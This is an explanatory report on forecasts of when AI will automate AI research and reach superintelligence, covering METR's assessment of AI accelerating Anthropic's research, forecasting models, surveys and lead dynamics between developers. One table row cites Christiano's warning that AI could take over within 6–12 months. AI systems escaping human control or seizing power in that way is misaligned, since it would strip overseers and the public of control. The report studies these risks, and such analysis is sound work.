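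For the revenue method, the forecasters noticed that the leading AI company's revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 ECI points, which is about a year's progress. They guessed how much revenue a company would have when it built an Automated Coder. In Kokotajlo's version, all three methods gave nearly the same date, although he chose the inputs for each by judgement.

The forecasters run the model many times, each time drawing the uncertain values at random from ranges they consider plausible. Then they adjust the result for whatever they think the model leaves out. In December 2025, Lifland moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes and a possible shortage of training data.

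Their August 2026 dates for an Automated Coder, after adjustment, look like this:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Three colleagues using the same model roughly agreed on how soon superintelligence could arrive, but differed by 40 years on how late it could arrive if something in the model was wrong.

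Once an Automated Coder exists, the model's dates for later milestones depend mostly on research taste. In the December 2025 version's median case, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the last if only taste were improving. In 38% of the simulations, each doubling was faster than the last, which was the usual cause of a very quick takeoff. If the first doubling took three months and each later one took 30% less time than the last, research speed would grow without bound within 3 / (1 − 0.7) = 10 months, unless it reached a physical or intellectual limit first.

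### The November revision

Lifland and colleagues revised their dates in November, mainly because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. They calculated that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7-fold. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the forecasting model had shown less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November.

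Among the simulations that matched the new estimate, the median date for a SAR was February 2027. The dates moved later when the simulations also had to show a 1.2-fold acceleration in May 2026, because those that remained were speeding up more slowly.

They also tried simpler extrapolations. Recent progress in research taste gave July or September 2027, Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated gave late 2027, and staff reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028.

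The agreement is less reassuring than it looks because most of these methods use recent data from one company, Anthropic, and an unusual year there would push several of them in the same direction. The filtered model also depends on a small group of simulations whose assumptions the forecasters had thought unlikely in August. Lifland and colleagues haven't settled on why their model was wrong, and call their analysis of that question highly preliminary.

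### What *AI 2027* forecast

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) had described a similar course of events 19 months earlier in *AI 2027*. In their scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain has a superhuman coder in March 2027, a SAR in August and superintelligence by the end of the year. They wrote the scenario one period at a time, asking what would follow from the last. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, though these methods don't make any single scenario likely to come true in detail.

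A detailed scenario is still useful for measuring the pace of AI progress, because events can be periodically compared with it. In April 2026, events were estimated to be moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which implied an Automated Coder in 2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the pace at 70–90%, and 75% implied an Automated Coder in mid-2027.

By November, they thought reality was five months ahead of the scenario, but only in how much AI was speeding up AI research. The August figure averaged many predictions, including some about politics and public attention that had turned out wrong. China, for example, had not merged its AI projects as it does in the scenario.

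### Surveying experts

The best-known expert survey comes from AI Impacts, a research group that in 2023 polled 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The median forecast was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition.

The researchers also asked some people for the chance that a milestone would arrive by a given year, and others for the year by which the chance would reach a given level. Both forms should reveal the same beliefs, but the answers differed greatly. The AI Futures Project concludes that most experts haven't thought much about AGI forecasting.

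In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its standing panel of experts and a group of superforecasters, people with excellent records on earlier forecasting questions. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median forecast for when was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

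Multiplying the panel's two medians (0.8 × 0.5) roughly suggests a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. The chance reaches 50% some years later, though readers can easily mistake 2050 for the date by which experts give even odds.

Surveys can capture obstacles that no benchmark measures, such as a researcher's sense that current methods lack something important. But most respondents can't see the companies' unreleased models, and knowing how to build AI doesn't necessarily mean knowing how to forecast it. Surveys are also slow, and neither of these included METR's November evidence.

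### Pooling public forecasts

On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, anyone can enter a date and change it as news arrives. The site combines the forecasts and scores them when questions resolve. On July 26, 2026, its forecasters expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. Each question had between 1,800 and 2,000 forecasters. These forecasts predate METR's report, so they don't show how forecasters reacted to it.

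A crowd can update its forecast within hours of news, but it is predicting when the exact criteria in the question will be met. The question on weakly general AI requires one system to pass several tests, including a school mathematics exam and the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The question on general AI also requires the system to be able to assemble a model car. A company could have a SAR that does all of its research and still not meet the criteria for general AI, because the SAR couldn't physically assemble the car. Both questions also require a public announcement, so a secret system wouldn't count.

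In prediction markets, people bet money on their forecasts, which gives them a reason to be careful. That incentive is weaker for distant dates, because a bet on 2040 ties up the stake for years. People who expect superintelligence to make money worthless, or to kill everyone, also have little reason to bet on it.

AI systems now equal or beat the best humans at ordinary forecasting questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. But when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago, they did significantly worse at conditional questions, such as what would happen to the economy if a particular party won an election. "When will a SAR arrive if nobody slows down?" is a conditional question, and nobody has a track record on anything like it.

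### The forecasts side by side

| Forecaster | Milestone | Condition | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | SAR | No substantial deliberate slowdown | November 2026 | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI | No substantial deliberate slowdown | November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano, as reported by thezvi | Takeover by AI | Present pace of progress | November 2026 | Possible within 6–12 months |
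| Mowshowitz, in thezvi | SAR | None stated | November 2026 | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | None | July 2026 | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system | None | July 2026 | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | It arrives before 2100 | April–May 2026 | Median 2047 |
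| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Same as for superforecasters | It arrives before 2100 | April–May 2026 | Median 2050 |
| AI Impacts | Machines outperform people at every task | No major disruption to science | 2023 | Median 2047 |
| AI Impacts | Full automation of every occupation | No major disruption to science | 2023 | Median 2116 |
| Naam | Long research tasks at AI companies | None | November 2026 | No date, but much later than benchmark trends imply |

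Other sceptics do give dates. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI was still about a decade away.

### Which disagreements are real?

The 69-year gap between AI Impacts' two dates comes from the wording of the questions. Much of the four-year gap between the Metaculus dates also comes from how the questions define their terms, because one requires robotics.

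Some forecasts give the earliest plausible date, which can be mistaken for the most likely one. Christiano warns that AI could take over within a year, and NDTV reported that Turner told an audience superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away. Someone could make either statement while putting the chance of it happening that soon at 15% and their median date in the 2030s.

Forecasts also differ in whether they allow for a slowdown. Suppose there is a 60% chance of a SAR in 2027 if nobody slows down, and a 30% chance of a pause long enough to prevent it. The overall chance is then 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%. Two people who accept both numbers could publish different forecasts, 60% if they assume no slowdown and 42% if they allow for a pause.

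Mowshowitz disagrees only slightly with Lifland's group about the chance of a SAR in 2027. He puts it at "not so far under 50%", and if nobody slows down, he would be surprised to see nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028.

The gap between Lifland's group and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts is much larger, and definitions don't explain it. The experts' AGI has to beat nine in ten professionals at every desk job. TED-AI has to match the top experts at virtually all of them, which is arguably harder, yet Lifland's group gives it roughly even odds before 2028. Part of the difference arises because the experts answered before METR's November report. But even in April, Kokotajlo and Lifland had medians of mid-2028 and mid-2030 for an Automated Coder. To agree with the experts, they would have had to expect TED-AI about 20 years after that.

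The forecasters disagree about whether progress on tasks a computer can grade will carry over to everything else, and whether the pace of progress since 2024 will last. Results should resolve some of this well before 2050. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores for 2025. Benchmarks can't settle the disagreement with Naam, though, because he accepts that the scores are rising.

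OpenAI's data on its own research would be a better test. No company would replace its researchers with agents that fail at one in five 16-minute tasks. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time has to start rising very quickly within the next few months.

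## How much is AI speeding up its own development?

The case for a SAR in 2027 rests mostly on signs that AI is speeding up AI research. Each better model can do more of the next round of research, but each round also uses up some of the easier improvements, so progress could speed up or slow down.

### When can the loop keep itself going?

Tom Davidson, who built one of the earlier forecasting models, expresses the condition as a number, *r*, which is how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles each time the total research ever put into it doubles. Efficiency here means how much work the software gets out of the same chips. If *r* is above 1, AI that does all the research can keep accelerating its own progress without new chips.

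The reason is easiest to see when *r* is exactly 1. Each doubling of efficiency then takes twice as much research as the one before, but the AI researchers are twice as productive, so they finish it in the same time. More generally, if *R* is the research total and *E* is efficiency, then *E* = *R*^*r*, and *R* grows at a rate proportional to *E*. Each doubling of efficiency takes

2^(1/*r* − 1)

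times as long as the last. That is about 1.35 when *r* is 0.7 and 0.85 when *r* is 1.3. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| Doubling of efficiency | Months if *r* = 0.7 | Months if *r* = 1 | Months if *r* = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Second | 8.1 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| Third | 10.9 | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Fourth | 14.6 | 6.0 | 3.7 |
| Fifth | 19.7 | 6.0 | 3.2 |
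| All five | 59 | 30 | 22 |

If *r* is 1.3, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 41 months. Real software would reach some limit first, and *r* would probably fall below 1 as good ideas ran out. If *r* is 0.7, progress keeps slowing unless the company adds chips, as companies regularly do.

AI can therefore speed up research a lot even if *r* is below 1. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast, even if progress doesn't keep accelerating. Outsiders can't measure *r* well, because developers don't publish how much research they do or how much each improvement saves.

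### What could slow it down?

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. If a company's AI gives it more research labour but its supply of chips for experiments stays the same, how much its research speeds up depends on how far labour can replace chips. The table compares three assumptions about this, and the last two treat labour and chips as equally important.

| Research labour | Labour can't replace chips at all | Labour replaces chips poorly | Labour replaces chips fairly well |
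|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.0 times the speed | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 10 times | 1.0 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 1.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 |

The last column uses a standard formula from economics, Cobb-Douglas, in which the speed of research is the square root of the product of labour and chips. The column before it uses the harmonic mean, which can never exceed two here, however many AI researchers the company has. Under that formula, a company would get a large early benefit from AI and then almost nothing more.

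Training runs may also limit the speedup. Suppose a new model takes three months of research followed by a three-month training run. If AI makes the research ten times as fast, the cycle shrinks from six months to 3.3, so the company develops models only 1.8 times as fast. It could avoid part of this delay by training smaller models or improving existing ones. But Davidson points out that some algorithms may work only at larger scales, and a company can't discover those any faster than it can build larger clusters.

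AI also has to choose good experiments. Trying many ideas can partly make up for poor judgement, as one Anthropic researcher suggested when describing how people can "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks" (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). That works when each experiment needs little compute, but if one takes a tenth of the company's chips for a month, the company needs to be fairly sure it is worth running.

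### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Outsiders had little evidence about this until November 5, 2026, when METR published its assessment of Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29. They conducted about 15 interviews and studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, spending on AI agents, and records of how much more efficient Anthropic's training had become. METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

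The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR fitted one trend to the scores of Anthropic's models before October 2025 and another to the scores since then. The later trend was 1.9 times as steep, which amounts to roughly two years of progress at the earlier rate every year. METR guesses that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, and the table also shows what each estimate would imply if that were right.

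| Estimate | Pace relative to before October 2025 | Pace due to AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AECI, main estimate | 1.9 times | 1.7 times |
| AECI, 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | 1.4 to 2.4 |
| AECI, other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 | 1.1 to 2.5 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 | 1.8 |

The 1.7 comes from taking 80% of the extra pace and adding it back to the old pace:

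1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72.

METR's overall judgement is also uncertain. Most, but not all, of the staff on the project agreed on a figure of about two, and METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

The 80% is much harder to check than the 1.9. METR is confident that training compute didn't start growing faster, which rules out the most obvious alternative explanation. It thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI's contribution has grown since. Rodriguez notes that the acceleration began around when Claude became able to write code alone for hours. That timing is consistent with an effect of AI, but it is weak evidence because METR doubts that AI caused most of the early acceleration.

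Most of the speed-up comes from AI assisting people. METR understood that AI couldn't yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life". It found no bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that seemed likely to stop progress in the next 12 months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and it isn't confident in this conclusion.

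### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, forecasts for future models, and METR's main reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI.

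Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, and that the information was also commercially sensitive. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that he agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was helping. His safety argument is reasonable if the methods would help rivals. But withholding the details also means that the public has to trust METR on one of the most important questions about AI.

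METR has a good record and published several facts that reflect badly on the process. Anthropic refused a small number of its requests for data. Partway through, the company dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between making models more capable and making them safer. One member of METR's team discussed a job at Anthropic during the period and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Bot Mutiny adds that METR acknowledged it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. None of this suggests that the main estimate is wrong, but it would be much more convincing if a second group with the same access confirmed it.

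### The models that nobody outside has used

METR could measure the acceleration partly because it saw scores for unreleased Anthropic models, which it identified by code names. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

These models noticeably change the estimate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic had reported a 1.7-fold acceleration in its documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, and that METR got 1.9 because it included newer models. Without the internal models, one could plausibly describe the data as a single jump when Anthropic built Mythos, with the same pace before and after.

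The internal models may not be far ahead of the public ones, though. A LessWrong user re-plotted METR's chart and noticed that two internal models scored 1.6 to 1.7 points higher than public models with the same dates (dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*). That is about three weeks of progress on METR's recent trend, which rises by about 29 points a year. The larger advantage comes from newer models such as Model 4, which Anthropic could use for research before anyone outside knew its scores.

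### Had Anthropic's progress doubled?

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. The company crosses it when it observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but wasn't part of the assessment, concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed it.

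In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of the same report, the company's central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97 (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR concluded that the public version had understated the acceleration.

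Anthropic was also losing confidence in its tests. Benzinga (2026) reported that the most concrete ones had begun to saturate, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to measure further improvement. In September, the company still found no sustained doubling, and it put the acceleration at 1.5-fold or more in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. That finding came before METR's report, so it isn't a rebuttal.

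By early November, Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9, it published documentation for Mythos 5.2, in which it judged that the model hadn't met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it said in a filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both judgements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's direction.

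Investors may like to hear that Anthropic's research is accelerating, but crossing the threshold requires the company to do more about security and monitoring. That makes its November admission somewhat more credible than a claim that would only benefit the company.

### How the companies measure automated research

Anthropic also rates how much of its AI research and development Claude does. On its index, the share that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the index could contain errors that favour Claude.

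Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it wouldn't explain a doubling of progress by itself. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, the company would finish in 74% of the time, or about 1.35 times as fast. To double progress, AI would also have to speed up much of the remaining 74%, which fits METR's finding that AI's main contribution is assistance.

Other measures show larger changes but are less direct measures of progress. Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the true gain, because more lines of code aren't necessarily better code. Tom's Hardware reports two other results from June, both unaudited. Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest and vaguest coding tasks in May, up 50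 percentage points in six months. In a recurring exercise in optimizing training code, Claude Opus 4 made the code run three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it run 52 times as fast in April 2026.

A 52-fold speed-up in one exercise shows that models have become much better at one useful and easily graded kind of AI research. It doesn't make training 52 times cheaper, because the exercise starts from code with known room for improvement, while human engineers have already optimised the code that Anthropic uses.

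OpenAI publishes its agents' success rates on its own research tasks, which Naam considers the best data from any company. By March 2028, OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher that can advance deep learning. Google published a chart similar to OpenAI's when it announced Gemini 4 Argon, but the chart covers only one period, so it doesn't show whether Google's pace has changed.

The three companies measure different things. Anthropic's index measures the share of work that AI leads, OpenAI's success rates measure how reliably AI does a given task, and only the AECI comes close to measuring how fast models improve. No published figure shows OpenAI or Google accelerating by as much as METR found at Anthropic.

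### How much faster do researchers have to work?

Cotra explains that if AI is making overall progress 1.7 times as fast, it must be speeding up researchers' work by considerably more than that.

Progress comes partly from better algorithms and partly from more training compute. Suppose compute contributed a share *c* of the old progress and still grows at the old rate. To make overall progress *a* times as fast, algorithms have to improve

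(*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

times as fast. If progress doubles and compute used to contribute half, algorithms have to improve three times as fast. If it contributed a third, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast.

Finding better algorithms takes both labour and chips for experiments. Under the Cobb-Douglas assumption, the labour needed rises with the square of the speed-up, so making algorithmic progress two to three times faster takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises her guess to about ten times, because Anthropic has been using up easy improvements faster for months and now needs more labour for each one.

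Cotra compares a tenfold gain to putting every researcher in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside. This differs from giving each researcher a team of ten, since ten people rarely do ten times as much useful work as one.

By the same calculation, the 1.7-fold acceleration would require algorithms to improve between 2.1 and 2.4 times as fast. Researchers would need about four to six times the labour to achieve this, before allowing for harder problems. This is why Lifland and colleagues call 1.7-fold faster progress a much bigger deal than making employees 1.7 times as productive.

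The result also counts against some of the possible limits on the speed-up. If shortages of chips always stopped extra labour from helping, AI couldn't have accelerated progress. The harmonic-mean assumption also looks doubtful, because it caps the speed-up in algorithms at a factor of two, and Anthropic seems to have exceeded that. But a higher cap, such as five, fits the evidence, and Anthropic might not reach it until AI does most of the research. Davidson always considered a later limit like this the most plausible.

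### From METR's estimate to a SAR in 2027

In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds of a SAR before 2029, which was earlier than his colleagues expected. In November, the end of 2028 was about 26 months away. If progress is twice as fast as he had assumed, those 26 months of work take 13, which moves the date to the end of 2027. This calculation is too simple, because his forecast already allowed for some acceleration, but it shows why one measurement could move everyone's dates by so much.

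Lifland and colleagues made several more careful estimates.

| What they extended | How | SAR date |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | A straight line through recent progress, with no further speed-up | July or September 2027 |
| Anthropic's automation index | The changing share of tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Gain in research speed per ECI point | A straight line through the increase in what each point adds | July or December 2027 |
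| Staff reports of their own productivity | An exponential curve | Mid-2028 |
| Davidson's simple model | Assumes that AI software keeps accelerating on fixed chips | Sometime in 2027 |
| Their own full model | Keeps only the simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The research-taste line matters most because it doesn't depend on a feedback loop. Even if AI never speeds up research any further, the past year's pace would produce a SAR by the end of 2027, provided that pace lasts and taste keeps improving along with the benchmarks.

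The two dates for the gain per ECI point depend on how much AI contributed in the past. Lifland and colleagues get December if staff reports of their productivity are accurate throughout, and July if AI contributed nothing meaningful a year ago, because all of the speed-up must then have happened in 12 months.

Davidson's model gives superintelligence in about a year if progress becomes self-sustaining, but it isn't evidence that progress will. Davidson is less confident of that than Lifland's group. He assesses the feedback loop in stages. He thinks it is now clear that better models produce far more research labour, and slightly more likely than before that this labour speeds up research as a whole. He also slightly raised his estimate of how much progress a given amount of research produces. He updated strongly towards earlier automation and moderately towards runaway progress, which he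 thinks "could go either way".

The full model gives the earliest date because it includes further automation. In the typical simulation that matches METR's estimate, AI's research taste was already as good as the median researcher's in September 2026. In other simulations, it was usually worse.

Keeping only the matching simulations treats METR's estimate as certain. Someone who still trusted the August model, and gave that much acceleration a 4% chance, would need strong evidence to consider a 1.7-fold acceleration as likely as a smaller one. The evidence would have to be 24 times more likely under the 1.7-fold acceleration (0.96 / 0.04 = 24). METR's estimate is noisy and its best evidence is redacted, so it may not be that strong. Lifland and colleagues' best reply is that their old model deserved less trust, because several methods that don't depend on it also point to 2027 or 2028.

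Other researchers changed their minds too. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. He now says he was seriously wrong, and that the report greatly raised his estimate of the chance of superintelligence within one to two years. Greenblatt's colleague Buck Shlegeris puts the chance that companies build superintelligence within the next year at about one in three, according to Rodriguez. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz changed his view less because he had already expected something similar.

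### Do the staff really work twelve times as fast?

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was twice what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. It is close to the tenfold gain that Cotra calculated, and she finds the match surprisingly good.

The match deserves little weight. METR considers these polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain doesn't carry over to a whole company. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. People also judge their own speed badly. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster.

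Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response to the April survey, explains what a fourfold gain would mean. Anthropic would have to value its AI as much as having every technical employee work four times as fast without it, including in meetings and when thinking. The author thought a gain that large was very unlikely at the time. A twelvefold gain is a much stronger claim, and staff who answered a quick poll may have been thinking only of the tasks where AI helps most.

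Cotra's tenfold figure depends on METR's doubling being real and on her assumptions about chips, but not on the polls. If AI sped up overall progress only 1.3-fold, the same method would give a labour gain of about 2- to 2.5-fold, before allowing for harder problems.

### Was it a jump, or catching up?

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the AECI scores show a smaller speed-up. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier Claude models, and larger runs usually bring a one-off improvement. Allowing for that jump, the pace since October 2025 is only about 1.4 times the old one. A jump of roughly eight AECI points would produce that figure, because it would leave 21 of the year's 29-point gain, which is 1.4 times the old rate of about 15 points a year.

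Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raised the same possibility about Mythos Preview, and suggested that Anthropic might also tune its models to its in-house benchmarks. In the LessWrong user's version of METR's chart, the points fit well with a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace. These are quick re-plots of a few points, so they can't establish which reading is right.

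METR had access to Anthropic's compute data, which Ord didn't, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. Shlegeris adds that the scores are only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic allowed it to publish, not the main reason for its conclusion. The redacted evidence made METR take the doubling more seriously. These are good reasons to lean towards METR's figure, but outsiders can't assess the redacted evidence.

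Anthropic may also have been catching up. When METR included models from every developer, it found an acceleration of only 1.4-fold. Either Anthropic's models had been unusually far behind before October 2025, or its rivals tune their models more closely to the benchmarks, which makes Anthropic's progress look smaller by comparison. Naam thinks catching up explains much of what the public record shows. The economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to find fault with METR's claim but was convinced after testing it on public data.

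Future scores should help separate these explanations. Anthropic now leads the public rankings, so it can no longer speed up by catching up. If its AECI scores keep rising by 29 points a year without another unusually large training run, both Ord's explanation and the catch-up explanation will look much weaker. On November 5, McCandlish promised to publish Anthropic's own analysis of its pace in the coming weeks, and these scores would be among the most useful things in it.

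The cause of the acceleration is also disputed. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it, though they leave open how much came from AI. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule this out, because a company can also spend more on experiments, data and staff. If spending is the main cause, the pace will depend on whether it can keep growing so quickly, and a better model will do less to speed up the next one. In July, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham introduced for METR a paper on the economics of recursive self-improvement, which considers whether AI's contribution could become self-sustaining.

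### Does it carry over to real work?

The AECI, like the ECI, covers tasks whose answers a computer can check. METR acknowledges that this could exaggerate the acceleration, but the index may also miss some progress. For example, AI's mathematics scores haven't been rising much faster than before, even though AI has begun to solve problems that had stumped mathematicians for decades.

Naam's objection is more serious because it concerns AI research itself. He argues that agents inside OpenAI and Google are reliable only at very short tasks. His figure of 16 minutes for OpenAI would be even lower if it didn't allow for vague or impossible tasks and faulty tools. He also notes that none of the data come from Anthropic, which hasn't published anything as detailed.

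Unreliable agents can still speed up a researcher who checks their work. Suppose a task takes a person six hours, and it takes half an hour to explain it to an agent and check the result. If the agent succeeds 35% of the time, as OpenAI's did at tasks of about this length in October, and the researcher does the task by hand whenever it fails, the average time is

0.5 + 0.65 × 6 = 4.4 hours,

so the researcher works about 1.4 times as fast. At 90% success, the time falls to 1.1 hours and the speed-up is about 5.5-fold. Even an agent that never failed would give only a twelvefold speed-up, because the half-hour remains.

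OpenAI's success rates are therefore compatible with AI making research noticeably faster, but it is hard to see how they could produce anything close to a twelvefold gain. Anthropic's internal models might be much more reliable than OpenAI's, or its researchers might have found better ways to use them. If neither is true, either the poll results are far too high or most of the benefit comes from quick tasks, which success rates on longer tasks don't measure.

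## How do the answers to who, where and when depend on each other?

If superintelligence arrives early, today's leaders would have the advantage, because nobody else would have time to catch up. A company that builds it in 2027 will almost certainly use chips from Taiwan, data centres that are already running or under construction, and methods close to today's. American companies have the best access to all of these. By the late 2030s, China could be making its own advanced chips and somebody could have found a replacement for language models, so today's leaders would have a much smaller advantage.

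For example, two forecasters could agree on how likely an American company is to be first if superintelligence is built in a given period, but one of them could expect it to be built sooner.

| Period | Chance an American company is first, if it arrives then | Chance it arrives then (early forecaster) | Chance it arrives then (late forecaster) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
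| 2029–2034 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| After 2034 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

For the early forecaster, the overall chance that an American company is first is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.76.

For the late forecaster, it is

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.64.

The two forecasters differ by 12 percentage points on who would build superintelligence, only because they disagree about when it would be built. If 2029 begins without superintelligence, both have to drop the first row and rescale the others. The early forecaster's chance then falls to 62% and the late forecaster's to 57.5%, which narrows the gap to 4.5 points.

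Learning who was first also changes the estimate of when. If the early forecaster learns only that a non-American developer was first, the probability of an arrival before 2029 falls from 50% to 21%. This is because the forecaster gave a non-American first a probability of 0.24, and only 0.05 of that comes from the years before 2029.

The same calculation can include place. Suppose an American company would do most of its training in the United States with probability 0.95, 0.85 and 0.7 in the three periods. The chance that an American company builds superintelligence mainly in the United States is then 68% for the early forecaster and 52% for the late one.

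Who builds superintelligence also depends on why it arrives late. If a war over Taiwan caused the delay, an American company would remain the favourite. If language models stalled, a laboratory with a different method would have a better chance. Under an agreement like the one in *AI 2040*, dozens of companies would reach superintelligence at about the same time. The 0.5 in the last row averages over all these cases.

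### What is a lead of months worth?

Suppose a follower is six months behind the leader. The leader then works at four times the old pace for six months, perhaps because its AI has started doing the research, while the follower keeps to the old pace. The table shows progress in months of work at the old pace.

| | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Six months later | 30 | 6 | 24 |

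The gap in capability is now four times as large. But the follower has just reached the level the leader had at the start, six months ago, so it is still only six calendar months behind. It will reach the leader's present level in another six months if it speeds up as the leader did, or in two years if it can't.

More generally, if the initial gap is *g* months and the leader works at *m* times the old pace for *t* months,

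gap = *g* + (*m* − 1) × *t*.

At the twofold pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, a six-month lag would amount to 12 months of progress at the old pace. In March 2025, Davidson estimated that a feedback loop in AI research would most likely compress three years of progress into one, and possibly as many as ten, according to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*. At those rates, the same lag would amount to 18 and 60 months. The lag on a benchmark chart could therefore stay the same while the difference in what the two developers can do grows rapidly.

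A lead also gives the leader time to work on safety. In another chapter of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner suggests that a developer might need to delay for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, the burst of progress that recursive self-improvement might cause. The developer would have room for that delay with a lead of two years but not two months.

### How copying and theft shrink a lead

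The example so far assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) gives the follower two sources of progress, its own research and whatever reaches it from the leader:

follower's speed = *a* + δ*G*,

where *a* is the speed of its own research, *G* is the gap and δ measures how easily the leader's advances spread. A larger gap leaves more to copy, so copying slows as the follower catches up. If the leader stops, the follower therefore needs longer to catch up than its original lag would suggest. The ratio between the two times is

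(1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) / *u*,

where *u* is the speed from copying divided by the speed from the follower's own research.

The AI Futures Project has proposed a lag of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about 12 months. With a lag of six months, the ratio of catch-up time to lag is 2, which requires *u* to be about 3.9, so copying would supply 80% of the follower's speed. That share is 94% with a lag of four months and 58% with a lag of eight. These shares follow from the model and the AI Futures Project's guess about the catch-up time, and nobody has measured them.

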